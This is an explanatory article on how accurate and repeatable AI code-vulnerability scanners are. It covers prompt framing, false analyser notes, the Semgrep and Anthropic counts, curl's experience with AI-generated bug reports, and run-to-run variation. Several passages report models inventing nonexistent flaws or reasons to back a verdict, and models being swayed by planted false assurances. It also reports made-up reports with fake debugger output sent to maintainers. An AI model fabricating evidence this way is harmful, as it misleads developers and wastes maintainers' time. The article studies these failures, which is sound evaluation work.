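*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same code, changing only the text around it. The experiment used 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and their patched versions, along with Java and Python functions that were all vulnerable.

One pair of prompts asked the model either to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" or to "identify potential violations" of them. The second wording takes for granted that there may be something to find. On the C and C++ code, it raised the share of vulnerable functions that the models flagged by 20 percentage points on average, but it also raised the share of patched functions that they flagged by 18 points. (A prompt that Semgrep used in its own tests went further and told the model that flaws had been reported.)

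In another pair of prompts, one mentioned the security breach that a missed flaw could cause, and the other mentioned the delays that false alarms cause. Recall was 25 points lower with the second prompt. Nearly all of this gap came from the mention of delays, which led models to approve code they would have flagged after a neutral prompt.

The researchers also varied the supposed author of the code and the result of an earlier check. They attributed the code to either a principal security engineer who had worked on Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, or a newly hired graduate. Most models flagged more code when it was attributed to the graduate. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged slightly more when it was attributed to the engineer, though Claude's difference was not statistically significant on the C and C++ code. Six of the eight models flagged more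 code when a note said an automated analysis had marked it "VULNERABLE" than when the note said "SAFE", while GPT-5.2 and Mistral flagged less. Averaged over all models and languages, the difference in recall between the alarming and reassuring text, as a percentage of recall with neutral text, was 33% for task framing, 24% for earlier verdicts and 18% for authors.

### More willing to flag, or better at telling code apart?

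Higher recall sounds like an improvement, but a model can find more flaws simply by flagging more of everything. In this made-up example, it judges 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions:

| | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 60 | 55 | 52% |
| More willing to flag | 80 | 75 | 52% |
| Better at telling code apart | 80 | 35 | 70% |

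The second and third rows have the same recall, but the model has become better at separating vulnerable code from safe code only in the third. Shahriar and colleagues found that their changes to the prompt produced results like the second row. Across 48 combinations of model and text, each extra point of recall raised the false positive rate by almost exactly one point. Precision stayed between roughly 49% and 55%, on a test set where flagging every function would have given 50%.

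This tradeoff is far worse in a real project, where flaws are rare. In the first section's example of 20 vulnerable functions among 10,000, a prompt that raised both rates by 20 percentage points would find four more flaws and add 1,996 false reports.

One tool can give fewer warnings than another and still find as many known flaws. In the project-scale study, Codex found 66 known C and C++ flaws and gave 163 warnings, while Claude Code found 65 and gave 244. The comparison is less clear on Java, where Claude Code found 28 more flaws but also gave 190 more warnings.

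After seeing an earlier "VULNERABLE" verdict, the models often backed their new verdicts with flaws that did not exist. Shahriar and colleagues argue that the false positive rate should not rise, because a closer look at safe code should not turn up a flaw. Their argument overlooks that the earlier verdict is evidence, which a reviewer who can't settle the question from the code alone may reasonably take into account. But that reviewer should then say that the case is uncertain.

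### Notes from another tool

Many scanners give a model the output of a static analyser, which includes specific claims about the code. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether models check such claims. They wrote their own analyser so that they would know which of its notes were true, then altered some of them. Some altered notes were false assurances, which listed a missing check as present in a vulnerable function. For example, one listed a number check on line 12, which contained only `return -1;`. Others were false alarms, which listed a check as missing from a patched function that had it. The model could disprove either kind by reading the function.

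False assurances misled several models. DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes about certain operations, but 64% when given false notes about the same operations. In a follow-up with seven more models, four had significant drops of 13 to 19 points.

False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the eleven model configurations. DeepSeek's chat model cleared more of the patched functions after a false alarm (79%) than with true notes (67%), apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could mostly spot both kinds of error but often didn't look for false assurances.

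Alarming text may therefore do more than make a model more willing to flag code. A claim about a particular line can prompt the model to re-examine the code, while the bare label "VULNERABLE" gives it nothing to check. However, Liu and Gao compared false notes with true notes rather than with no notes, so they did not show that alarms from a static analyser are harmless.

Telling the model to be sceptical did not reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised DeepSeek's detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions. On a new set, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. Asking the model to check each note in a separate request before the main review worked better, raising the rate from 54% to 66% on unseen functions. For a second model, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

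### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

A model can also invent evidence when its verdict is correct. One of the test functions that Ullah and colleagues used in 2023 replaces special characters in a text with longer codes. It accepts at most 31 characters and stores the result in a 129-byte buffer, which allows for four bytes per character. But it turns each ampersand into five characters, so 31 ampersands need 155 bytes and overflow the buffer. A version of PaLM2 correctly answered that the code could write past the end of the buffer, but gave the false reason that the program never checks the length of the input. The function does check, and stops if the input is too long.

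To measure such errors, the researchers had security experts write the correct explanation for each test, then automatically compared the models' reasoning with it. They concluded that this reasoning was often wrong even when the verdict was right.

Newer models do this too. Shahriar and colleagues looked at nine vulnerable functions that GPT-5.2 called safe after a neutral prompt but vulnerable when told that a senior security engineer had written them. All nine changes counted as improvements in recall, but GPT-5.2 named the real flaw in only two cases, was partly right in two and was wrong in five.

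In one of the five, the program assumes that certain names in a file are unique and crashes if they aren't. After the neutral prompt, GPT-5.2 called the function safe and said its pointers led to "stable elements". After the prompt about the senior engineer, it reported a "potential dangling pointer" (a pointer to memory that is no longer valid) in the same code. Neither answer mentioned the duplicate names. The prompts limited explanations to ten words, which may have made the reasoning worse, but a short answer could still have named the right problem.

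The use-after-free study by Hu and colleagues, in which models seldom named the correct type of weakness, also tested a way to catch such errors. Their system, VERA, has a model set out its reasoning in a fixed format so that a program can check many of its statements against the code. Language models that judged the explanations by reading them as ordinary prose missed 87% of the reasoning flaws that VERA's mechanical checks found. That figure covers only the kinds of error VERA can detect. Errors in following the path of execution were most common in functions with many loops. So far, VERA handles only memory flaws in C and C++.

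## How often are the reports wrong in real projects?

Researchers judged which findings were true for most of the figures so far. In everyday use, reviewers hired by the company behind the tool do this, or maintainers, the developers who look after an open-source project. The share of findings they have reported as correct ranges from under 5% in 2025 to 94% in November 2026. The models improved a great deal in between, but the rates also differ because some reviewers counted only vulnerabilities as correct, while others counted any real bug.

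### 445 findings in 2025

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) gives a full count of real and false findings from the earlier period. Researchers at Semgrep, which sells code scanners, ran the two coding agents on 11 open-source Python web applications totaling more than 800,000 lines. They reviewed all 445 findings by hand and tested most of them on a running copy of the application. The table shows how many were real.

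| Type of flaw | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Codex (o4-mini) |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass (getting past a login or permission check) | 6 of 58 (10%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| Insecure direct object reference (reaching someone else's record by changing its identifier) | 13 of 59 (22%) | 0 of 5 |
| Path traversal | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 (5%) | 0 of 5 |
| Server-side request forgery (making the server send requests for the attacker) | 8 of 65 (12%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
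| Cross-site scripting (running the attacker's script in another visitor's browser) | 12 of 74 (16%) | 0 of 28 |
| **All** | **46 of 330 (14%)** | **21 of 115 (18%)** |

Semgrep calls these percentages "true positive rates" and gives "false positive rates" of 86% and 82%. By the definitions in the first section, the first set is precision and the second is false discovery rates. "True positive rate" usually means recall, which Semgrep acknowledges it could not measure.

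The agents did worst where they had to follow data through several files, as with SQL injection. They also often recommended safer ways to build database queries that were already safe. Semgrep counted these reports as false, though a developer might not mind the advice. Many reports of insecure object references looked right on reading but proved wrong when the researchers tested them. Precision for this type of flaw varied widely between applications. In one application, all ten of Claude Code's reports were real, while in another, none of its seven were.

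Semgrep's prompt probably made the results worse. For each of the six vulnerability types in each of the 11 applications, Semgrep told the agent that someone had already reported "several" vulnerabilities of that type and asked it to find them all. In the previous section's experiments, prompts that presumed flaws led to more false alarms. Semgrep also tried a ready-made review command from Anthropic, with a different prompt, on three of the applications. It found a single cross-site scripting flaw across all three.

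Repeating a scan also changed the results. The researchers ran the same prompt three times on three of the applications, looking only for insecure object references. On one application, the runs gave 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. Semgrep points out that vulnerability-tracking software often assumes a finding has been fixed once it stops appearing, so an unstable scanner can cause the software to close a real problem and later reopen it as a new one.

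Sonnet 4 and o4-mini are now several generations old, so the 14% and 18% figures describe tools from mid-2025 rather than current ones, but some later results look similar. In the project-scale study described earlier, most of Claude Code's warnings were still false with a 2026 model, although few of Codex's warnings on C and C++ code were false.

### Anthropic's 94%

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it held back from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Six outside security firms checked most of them, and Anthropic checked a small number itself. The reviewers judged 90.6% valid but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, so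 more than a quarter of the findings were real bugs that were less serious than the model had claimed.

A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) has newer and larger numbers. By November 2, Anthropic's Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). This rate takes into account the rejected candidates, which many announcements of this kind leave out.

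The 94% is not a reliable estimate for the other candidates, because the firms review critical and high-severity findings first rather than a random sample. No outside reviewer has checked 83% of the candidates. The model may be more accurate on the serious cases, where a crash is often easy to reproduce, or it may be more likely to exaggerate them. The published totals don't show which is true.

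"Valid" also means only that the firms reproduced the issue and judged it a real bug. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed findings include duplicates and ones the maintainers won't fix. Some of those they won't fix fall outside what a project tries to defend against, or affect code that nothing normally reaches, and some of these would not meet the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. Anthropic describes the number of true positives as only "one proxy for impact" and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slow to accumulate. It knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 findings it had reported to maintainers by November 2.

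Anthropic sent 3,225 of those 5,087 reports to maintainers without outside review. Some of the maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. Anthropic warns that these 3,225 may include false positives, and it gives no confirmation rate for them. In November it lowered three of its totals, mainly because many reported findings duplicated its own earlier ones.

Outsiders can check little of this. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a June post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic now publishes a ledger with a digital fingerprint for each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that anyone can later confirm that it has not altered a report. But nobody can use the ledger to recount the 367 findings that the firms rejected. The maintainers' own verdicts are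 mostly missing too, because only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer after five months, as calculated by VulnCheck, a security vendor.

### Successes counted without the failures

Results from Mozilla, Google and OpenAI are even harder to turn into an error rate. Anthropic's May update reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model in version 148. A fix by the people who own the code is good evidence that a finding was real, but the 271 could have come from 300 reports or from 3,000. The update also reports that Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's delivery network, found 2,000 bugs with a false positive rate that its team considers better than human testers', but it doesn't give the rate.

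Some of the evidence on Google's Big Sleep and OpenAI's Codex Security comes from curl, a program and code library for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and leader, writes about its security reports on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. In August 2025 the Big Sleep team sent curl a report that became a CVE. It was the first accurate report the project had received that seemed to involve AI. Over the following months, three AI tools, including Codex Security, together led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl and perhaps a dozen or more CVEs. These figures also count what the maintainers accepted.

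Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. The other findings were not necessarily all false, since this kind of filtering can also remove duplicates and trivial bugs. Still, the accuracy of the reports maintainers receive can be very different from the accuracy of the model.

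Counts of confirmed findings also don't show what the tools missed. In August 2026 Stenberg wrote that Mythos and Codex Security could find nothing more in curl. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that the security company AISLE then sent 29 findings, which led to six CVEs. Fort works for AISLE, but the CVEs are public.

### A bug or a vulnerability?

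curl's maintainers have twice judged a complete list of findings from Anthropic's models, which makes their verdicts unusually useful. In May 2026 they received a scan by Mythos with five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours' work, the security team agreed with one, which it rated low in severity. Three were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The scan also listed about twenty bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among those.

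In November, curl received a much larger list after signing up for a service for projects that want faster results. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, projects that sign up receive reports with no human review. curl got 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, and the scanner rated one medium and 44 low. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the maintainers confirmed five, all at low severity. They classed 36 as "just bugs" and three as not bugs. The last was completely wrong. It had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

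So the same list was 11% or 91% right, depending on the question. The table compares it with the other counts. A dash means the source gives no such figure.

| Findings | Who judged them | Number judged | Vulnerabilities | Real problems of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 2025 | Semgrep | All 330 | 14% | – |
| Codex, 2025 | Semgrep | All 115 | 18% | – |
| Claude models, to November 2026 | Firms hired by Anthropic | 6,376 of 37,966 | – | 94% |
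| Mythos on curl, May 2026 | curl's security team | All 5 | 20% | 40% |
| OSS Scanner on curl, November 2026 | curl's maintainers | All 45 | 11% | 91% |

The 91% from curl is close to the 94% from Anthropic's reviewers, which suggests that current models are usually right that something is wrong with the code. The match may be partly luck, because the reviewers saw mostly serious findings and curl's were nearly all minor. Curl has few easy vulnerabilities left after decades of searching by experts and automated tools, and the project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11% doesn't mean that the scanner was worse than Semgrep's agents of 2025. Some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities under the project's earlier practice.

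Models seem to struggle with that standard in particular. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg describes reports that depend on combinations of options nobody is likely to use, or on failures so obvious that any programmer would notice them at once. The code does misbehave in these cases, but fixing it protects no one. He also writes that the project cannot ignore low-severity reports, because if it refuses a CVE for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another organisation will assign one.

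### What arrived in curl's inbox

The reports that strangers send to curl form a longer but messier record. From 2019 the project paid for valid reports through HackerOne, a platform that runs "bug bounty" programmes. It paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). Over the years curl paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and somewhat more than 15% of submissions were real.

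The curl project then began receiving reports that language models had made up. Brockmeier describes one from May 2025 about a supposed flaw in how curl handles HTTP/3, a newer version of the protocol that web browsers use. The report included a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The debugger session was fake, and the function it identified as the cause did not exist in curl. Stenberg admitted that he had wasted far too much time on the report. According to an announcement on daniel.haxx.se, the share of reports that the team could confirm fell below 5% during 2025.

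According to AMR, a bug hunter writing on the website of the bounty platform Bugcrowd, curl received 20 submissions in the first 21 days of 2026, seven of them within 16 hours, and none described a vulnerability. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg hoped that removing the money would give people less reason to submit made-up reports.

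He saw little effect at first, and on February 4 he posted that ending the bounty "may not make much difference". Later that month he wrote that reports had dropped substantially, though he suspected that some reporters had not found the new address yet. GitHub's system worked poorly for the team, so curl went back to HackerOne on March 1, still without a bounty.

After that the reports changed. By April, they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the team was confirming 15–16% of them, as in the years before the flood. Almost all the reports involved AI. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that made-up reports had been practically gone since spring, and that he no longer used the word "slop" because the reports were typically accurate, though far too long. Many came with a working demonstration of the problem.

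Even with a confirmation rate of 15%, 85% of the reports described no vulnerability. Stenberg says about 43% of reports described ordinary bugs for much of 2026. If both figures hold for the same reports, around two in five described neither a vulnerability nor a bug that the team accepted. Some of these were probably duplicates, which have become common now that many people run similar tools on the same code.

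The workload has grown even though the accuracy recovered. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, wrote that the security team of seven was receiving three or four reports a week in September 2025. At a confirmation rate of 5%, that is about one real vulnerability every six weeks. By mid-2026 the team was getting more than one report a day. At 15%, that is roughly one real vulnerability a week and six reports that are not, about twice as many as before. A plausible report also takes longer to dismiss than an obvious fake. Stenberg estimated hours to days for each one in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the slides for a talk in October.

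Later that month, new reports rose to about ten a day for a while, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of October 24, 2026. curl responded by asking people to file low- and medium-severity reports in public, where anyone can help assess them. This lets attackers see unfixed flaws earlier, but Stenberg accepted this risk because the maintainers could not keep up otherwise.

### HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Nextcloud

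While the reports sent to curl were improving in the spring, two organisations that deal in paid reports were complaining about low-quality submissions, a problem curl no longer had. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality. Nextcloud, which makes software for storing and sharing files, paused its paid programme in April over a "massive increase of low-quality reports".

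HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, was more hopeful in the same article and said that "higher quality" submissions made with AI had recently increased. None of the three gave a confirmation rate. Both platforms also sell help with sorting good reports from bad, so they benefit when customers worry about bad reports but still want good ones.

curl may never have been typical. When HackerOne compared it with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, curl's volume had risen sharply over four quarters while the others had stayed mostly flat or dropped slightly. Stenberg could not explain why.

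### Better models, no money, or different people?

Stenberg's blog supports at least three explanations for curl's recovery. The models may have stopped making things up. People who sent in unchecked output in the hope of a reward may have given up once there was none. Or more skilled people may have started looking at curl. These explanations overlap, since removing the reward would work mainly by changing who sends reports.

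Within about three months, curl dropped the bounty, changed platform twice and saw the quality of reports rise. New models were coming out at the same time, so the possible causes are hard to separate. The confirmation rates combine everyone's reports, so we can't tell from them whether the same people got better or different people were reporting.

Bounties can't fully explain the bad reports. One listener at Stenberg's talk in February said that their project had never paid a bounty and had still seen a 600% increase in bad reports. Ruby, Node and Rails paid bounties and saw no such rise in volume, and curl's volume came back to twice its old level with no reward on offer. Still, Bugcrowd's and Nextcloud's troubles in March and April are a reason to think that payment matters. Reporters there could use the same models as curl's reporters, so better models alone were not enough to stop the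 bad reports.

Skilled people clearly matter too, and the tools of 2025 could produce good results when someone competent used them. In September 2025, when curl still paid for reports and the made-up ones were near their worst, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of them found with the AI scanner ZeroPath. The maintainers merged about 50 fixes from it and saw few obvious false positives. AISLE's staff sent accurate reports in the same period, and in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) Stenberg credits them with 35 published CVEs, more than any other group or person.

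Stenberg's evidence that the change is due to better models is an informal poll on the social network Mastodon in April. Developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same rise in the volume and quality of reports. They chose to answer and gave no figures, but so many projects are unlikely to have dropped their bounties or attracted a new crowd of experts in the same few months.

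The 45 findings from OSS Scanner are better evidence because nobody was paid for them and no human reporter had picked out the good ones, so they come close to isolating the model and its harness. Only four described no real problem, which makes it hard to believe that curl's reports are better now only because careful people are filtering them. The findings can't show how much of the change in March was due to the models, because nobody had sent curl the unfiltered output of a comparable scanner a year earlier. Running a 2025 model and a current one on the same version of curl, with the same harness, would help answer that if maintainers judged the findings without knowing which model produced them.

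## How much do the findings change when the same scan is repeated?

Most of the error rates so far come from scanning each project once. Semgrep repeated a few scans and got lists of findings that only partly overlapped. Larger experiments have measured this variation in two ways. Some count how often the tool finds a flaw that the researchers already know about, and others compare everything the tool reports from one run to the next.

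### A known flaw, scanned again and again

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (May 2025), the vulnerability researcher Sean Heelan described running OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on the same code from ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He had already found a use-after-free bug there by hand. During one kind of login, the code could free the user's record and then use it again. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, enough to work out the whole flaw. He told it in the prompt to look for use-after-free bugs and to report nothing rather than risk a false positive.

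o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no bug in 66 and gave false positives in 28. These figures add up to 102, so either one of the counts is slightly off or a couple of runs fall into two groups. Either way, someone who ran the scan once would probably have decided that the code was clean. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Sonnet 3.5 never did. Heelan describes o3's result as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but with counts this small the gap could be chance. If each model had run only once, all three would most likely have missed the flaw.

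Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines, covering all the commands that ksmbd handles. It found the known flaw in only 1 run of 100, so a finding that appears that rarely can still be real. The other runs contained a report of a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about, in the code for logging off, and this became CVE-2025-37899. He estimated the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50, so finding the new flaw meant reading many useless reports.

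Even the reports that correctly identified the login flaw differed on how to repair it. Heelan's first repair was incomplete because a second connection could still briefly use the freed memory. Some of o3's reports proposed the same incomplete repair, while others included the reason it would fail.

Models from 2026 still vary between runs. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* tested six of them on four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability. The researchers gave each model five prompts per plugin, for a total of 20 tasks, and ran each task three times. They called a task consistent if the model found the vulnerability in all three runs or missed it in all three.

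| Model | Found, run 1 | Found, run 2 | Found, run 3 | Consistent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 50% | 45% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 50% | 45% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 70% | 65% | 75% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50% | 35% | 60% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 35% | 35% | 50% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 35% | 30% | 45% | 50% |

Qwen 3.5 had the steadiest detection rate in the study, finding the vulnerability in exactly 7 of its 20 tasks in every run. But its result changed between runs on half of the 20 tasks, which the detection rate alone doesn't show.

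The consistency figures also make the models look somewhat better than they are, because a model that always misses a flaw counts as consistent. In 90 attempts, no model found the vulnerability in one of the plugins, so a quarter of every model's tasks automatically counted as consistent. Without that plugin, Gemini's figure would be 93% and each Qwen model's would be 33%, compared with a 25% chance that three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way.

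Agents that attack a running system also show a mix of steady and unsteady results. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four older models 100 times each against a test server with three deliberately weak services. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got into all three in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in 56 and a small Qwen model in 25. All 39 of Claude's failures were runs cut short by an outage at Anthropic.

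The sequence of attack stages varied even more between runs than the result did. GPT-4o mini followed 98 different sequences in its 100 runs, compared with 69 for Qwen and 48 for Gemini. Claude followed 28, but that figure isn't comparable with the others. The outage ended many of Claude's runs early, and Erdem had accidentally left its temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, at 1.0 instead of 0.3.

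### Comparing whole lists of findings

In most scans, nobody knows in advance what there is to find, so the whole list of findings matters. Tal and colleagues designed Snyk's benchmark mainly to test how repeatable such lists are. It consists of 300 scans, five for each tool on each application. They grouped the models' findings by whether they matched one of the scanner's findings.

The table shows how often each finding reappeared in repeated scans. Medium, high and max refer to how much reasoning the model was set to do. The totals count a flaw once for each configuration that reported it.

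| Claude configuration | Unmatched findings | In one run only | In all five runs | Matched findings in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, medium | 5 | 0 | 3 | 25 of 25 |
| Opus 4.6, high | 6 | 1 | 3 | 25 of 26 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 36 | 17 | 6 | 26 of 35 |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium | 60 | 37 | 5 | 29 of 36 |
| Sonnet 4.6, high | 54 | 25 | 5 | 29 of 36 |
| **All** | **161** | **80** | **22** | **134 of 158** |

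Of the findings that matched Snyk's own answer key, 85% appeared in all five runs. Of the unmatched findings, 14% appeared in all five and half appeared in only one. The answer key is unreviewed, and "unmatched" means only that Snyk's scanner had no corresponding finding. These figures therefore don't show whether real findings recur more often than false ones, although Tal and colleagues at one point call the matched findings "true positives".

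The unmatched findings include the false `dbQuery` report and the probably real injection that Snyk's scanner missed. Each appeared in every model run on its project. If the models gave the same line number each time, these two reports account for 10 of the 22 unmatched findings that appeared in all five runs.

The variation barely shows in the overall scores. More than 60% of the unmatched findings from Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort appeared only once, but the standard deviation of its F1 score was 0.9 percentage points. Overall scores also barely showed the variation between the detectors trained with different random seeds.

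In an experiment published in September 2026 in *The History Is the Detector*, IBM researchers removed one source of variation by fixing in advance which code the model would judge. Their system, BugStone-E2E, derives rules from past CVE fixes. An ordinary program applied these rules to one version of Pillow, a Python library for handling images, and produced the same list of 8,115 suspicious places each time. OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini then judged which of them were bugs, and the researchers repeated this ten times.

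Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings, but the ten runs together reported 243 different places. Only 56 of these appeared in every run, 55 appeared in just one, and the other 132 appeared in two to nine runs. On average, a run reported 55% of the 243 places.

The same experiment looks much more stable if we count every place the model checked. About 93% of the 8,115 places got the same result in all ten runs, mostly because the model never flagged them. A developer sees only the flagged places, so the figures for the 243 findings are more useful.

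BugStone sometimes made several judgements about the same place in one run. Of the findings that more than one judgement called a bug, 73.0% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 15.8% of those backed by a single judgement. A user could therefore get some idea from one scan of which findings are stable. The test did not establish whether the findings were true, because it stopped before the stage where BugStone runs the program to check them.

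The variation affected real vulnerabilities as well as doubtful reports, though the evidence is limited. The tested version of Pillow had 21 vulnerabilities that later became public, but only five were among the code locations sent to the model. A typical run found one of those five, and the ten runs together found four. Repeating the model's judgements could not have found the other 16, because their locations were never sent to it.

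This result comes from one model on one project, and the amount of variation depends on the harness. The findings from ten runs of OpenAI's Codex security scanner on the same version of Pillow overlapped much less than those from BugStone's runs, although the two tools report findings at different stages.

### When are two findings the same?

To compare two lists of findings, researchers first have to decide which findings count as the same. They usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of findings that appear in both lists divided by the number of distinct findings across the two lists. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists.

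Suppose two scans of an invented application each report three flaws:

- **Run 1:** path traversal at `files.js` line 40, path traversal at `files.js` line 88, and SQL injection at `users.js` line 12.
- **Run 2:** path traversal at `files.js` line 41, path traversal at `upload.js` line 9, and SQL injection at `users.js` line 30.

A developer who reads the code finds that lines 40 and 41 of `files.js` belong to the same faulty statement. Line 9 of `upload.js` is where an attacker's filename enters the program, and line 88 of `files.js` is where the program uses it, so those two reports describe one flaw from opposite ends. The two SQL injections are separate mistakes. The overlap then depends on the matching rule:

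| Two findings are the same if they share | In both lists | Different findings in total | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type, file and line | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Root cause | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Type and file | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Type | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

The scans are the same in every row, but agreement ranges from none to perfect depending on how findings are matched. Matching by root cause is the most useful for a developer, who wants to know how many things need fixing, but someone has to read the code to do it. Matching by type and file gives a similar number here partly by accident, because it counts the two SQL injections as one finding and the flaw that spans two files as two.

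Snyk's benchmark applies a looser rule to matched findings than to unmatched ones. Tal and colleagues credited a model with a matched finding if it reported the right type of flaw at any location. They counted an unmatched finding as repeated only if the type, file and line were all the same. A model that reported an unmatched flaw at line 40 in one run and line 41 in the next would therefore seem to have made two findings, each seen once. This may explain part of the large difference in stability between matched and unmatched findings. BugStone avoids the problem because its list of locations is fixed before the model sees it.

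Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, matched findings by root cause. They ran each of 24 model and harness combinations twice on about 150 files from a real program whose vulnerabilities were not yet public. They call matching the hardest part of scaling up the study, because models described the same cause in different words or gave different locations, and some reports combined several causes. A finding counted as confirmed only if it passed review by a different model and had a working proof of concept.

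For example, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 found 127 confirmed vulnerabilities in its first run and 115 in its second, with 82 in both:

$$J = \frac{82}{127 + 115 - 82} = \frac{82}{160} \approx 0.51$$

The same result can sound better or worse depending on which accurate percentage we report. The two runs shared 51% of their combined findings, the second run repeated 65% of the first run's findings, and each run contained, on average, 76% of the combined list.

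Across the 24 combinations, the Jaccard index ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. The highest value came from Gemma, a small model that found 19 vulnerabilities and then the same 19 plus four more. GLM-5.3 found about six times as many with much less overlap, so a high index can just mean that a model finds few vulnerabilities. Some of the variation came from changed settings. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, found 35 vulnerabilities in the first run and 64 in the second, which used a different reasoning setting. But GPT-5.5 had an index of only 0.56 with no reported change in settings. These were confirmed findings, so false reports can't explain the variation.

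Studies measure the overlap between runs differently, so their figures need converting before we compare them. *The History Is the Detector* reports that 79% of the findings from one run of BugStone also appeared in another. For two lists of equal length, a share $s$ corresponds to a Jaccard index of $s/(2-s)$, so 79% is about 0.65. That is within the range in the harness study and slightly above GPT-5.6 Luna's 0.62.

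The share of findings that a single run captures also depends on how many runs are combined, because each added run can lengthen the combined list. An average BugStone run found 55% of everything that ten runs found together, but about 81% of what two runs found together. In the harness study, which used two runs, the corresponding range was 68% to 91%. Those figures would almost certainly be lower with ten runs.

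### How much do different models agree?

If repeated runs of one model give different findings, different models should disagree too. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the security company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three open-source projects, using the same harness and the same version of the code for each model. The models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 candidate issues by removing duplicates, false positives, documented behaviour and flaws that an attacker could not reach. Only one of the 121 issues appeared in all three models' findings, while 20 appeared in two models' findings and 100 in only one model's.

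Mitchell does not report how many times each model ran or how Echo matched findings. If each model ran once, variation between runs would explain some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. In the harness study, the Jaccard index between two runs of the same model was 0.51 for GLM-5.3 and 0.58 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With that much overlap, far more than one of the 121 issues would normally appear on all three lists. This comparison is rough because the harness study used a different program and harness.

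The models also rated severity differently. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as documented behaviour. Echo's tests led to a rating of low. A model can therefore detect the same behaviour as another without reporting it as a vulnerability. Overall, the models rated 45% of the issues high or critical, but only 26% kept such a rating after validation.

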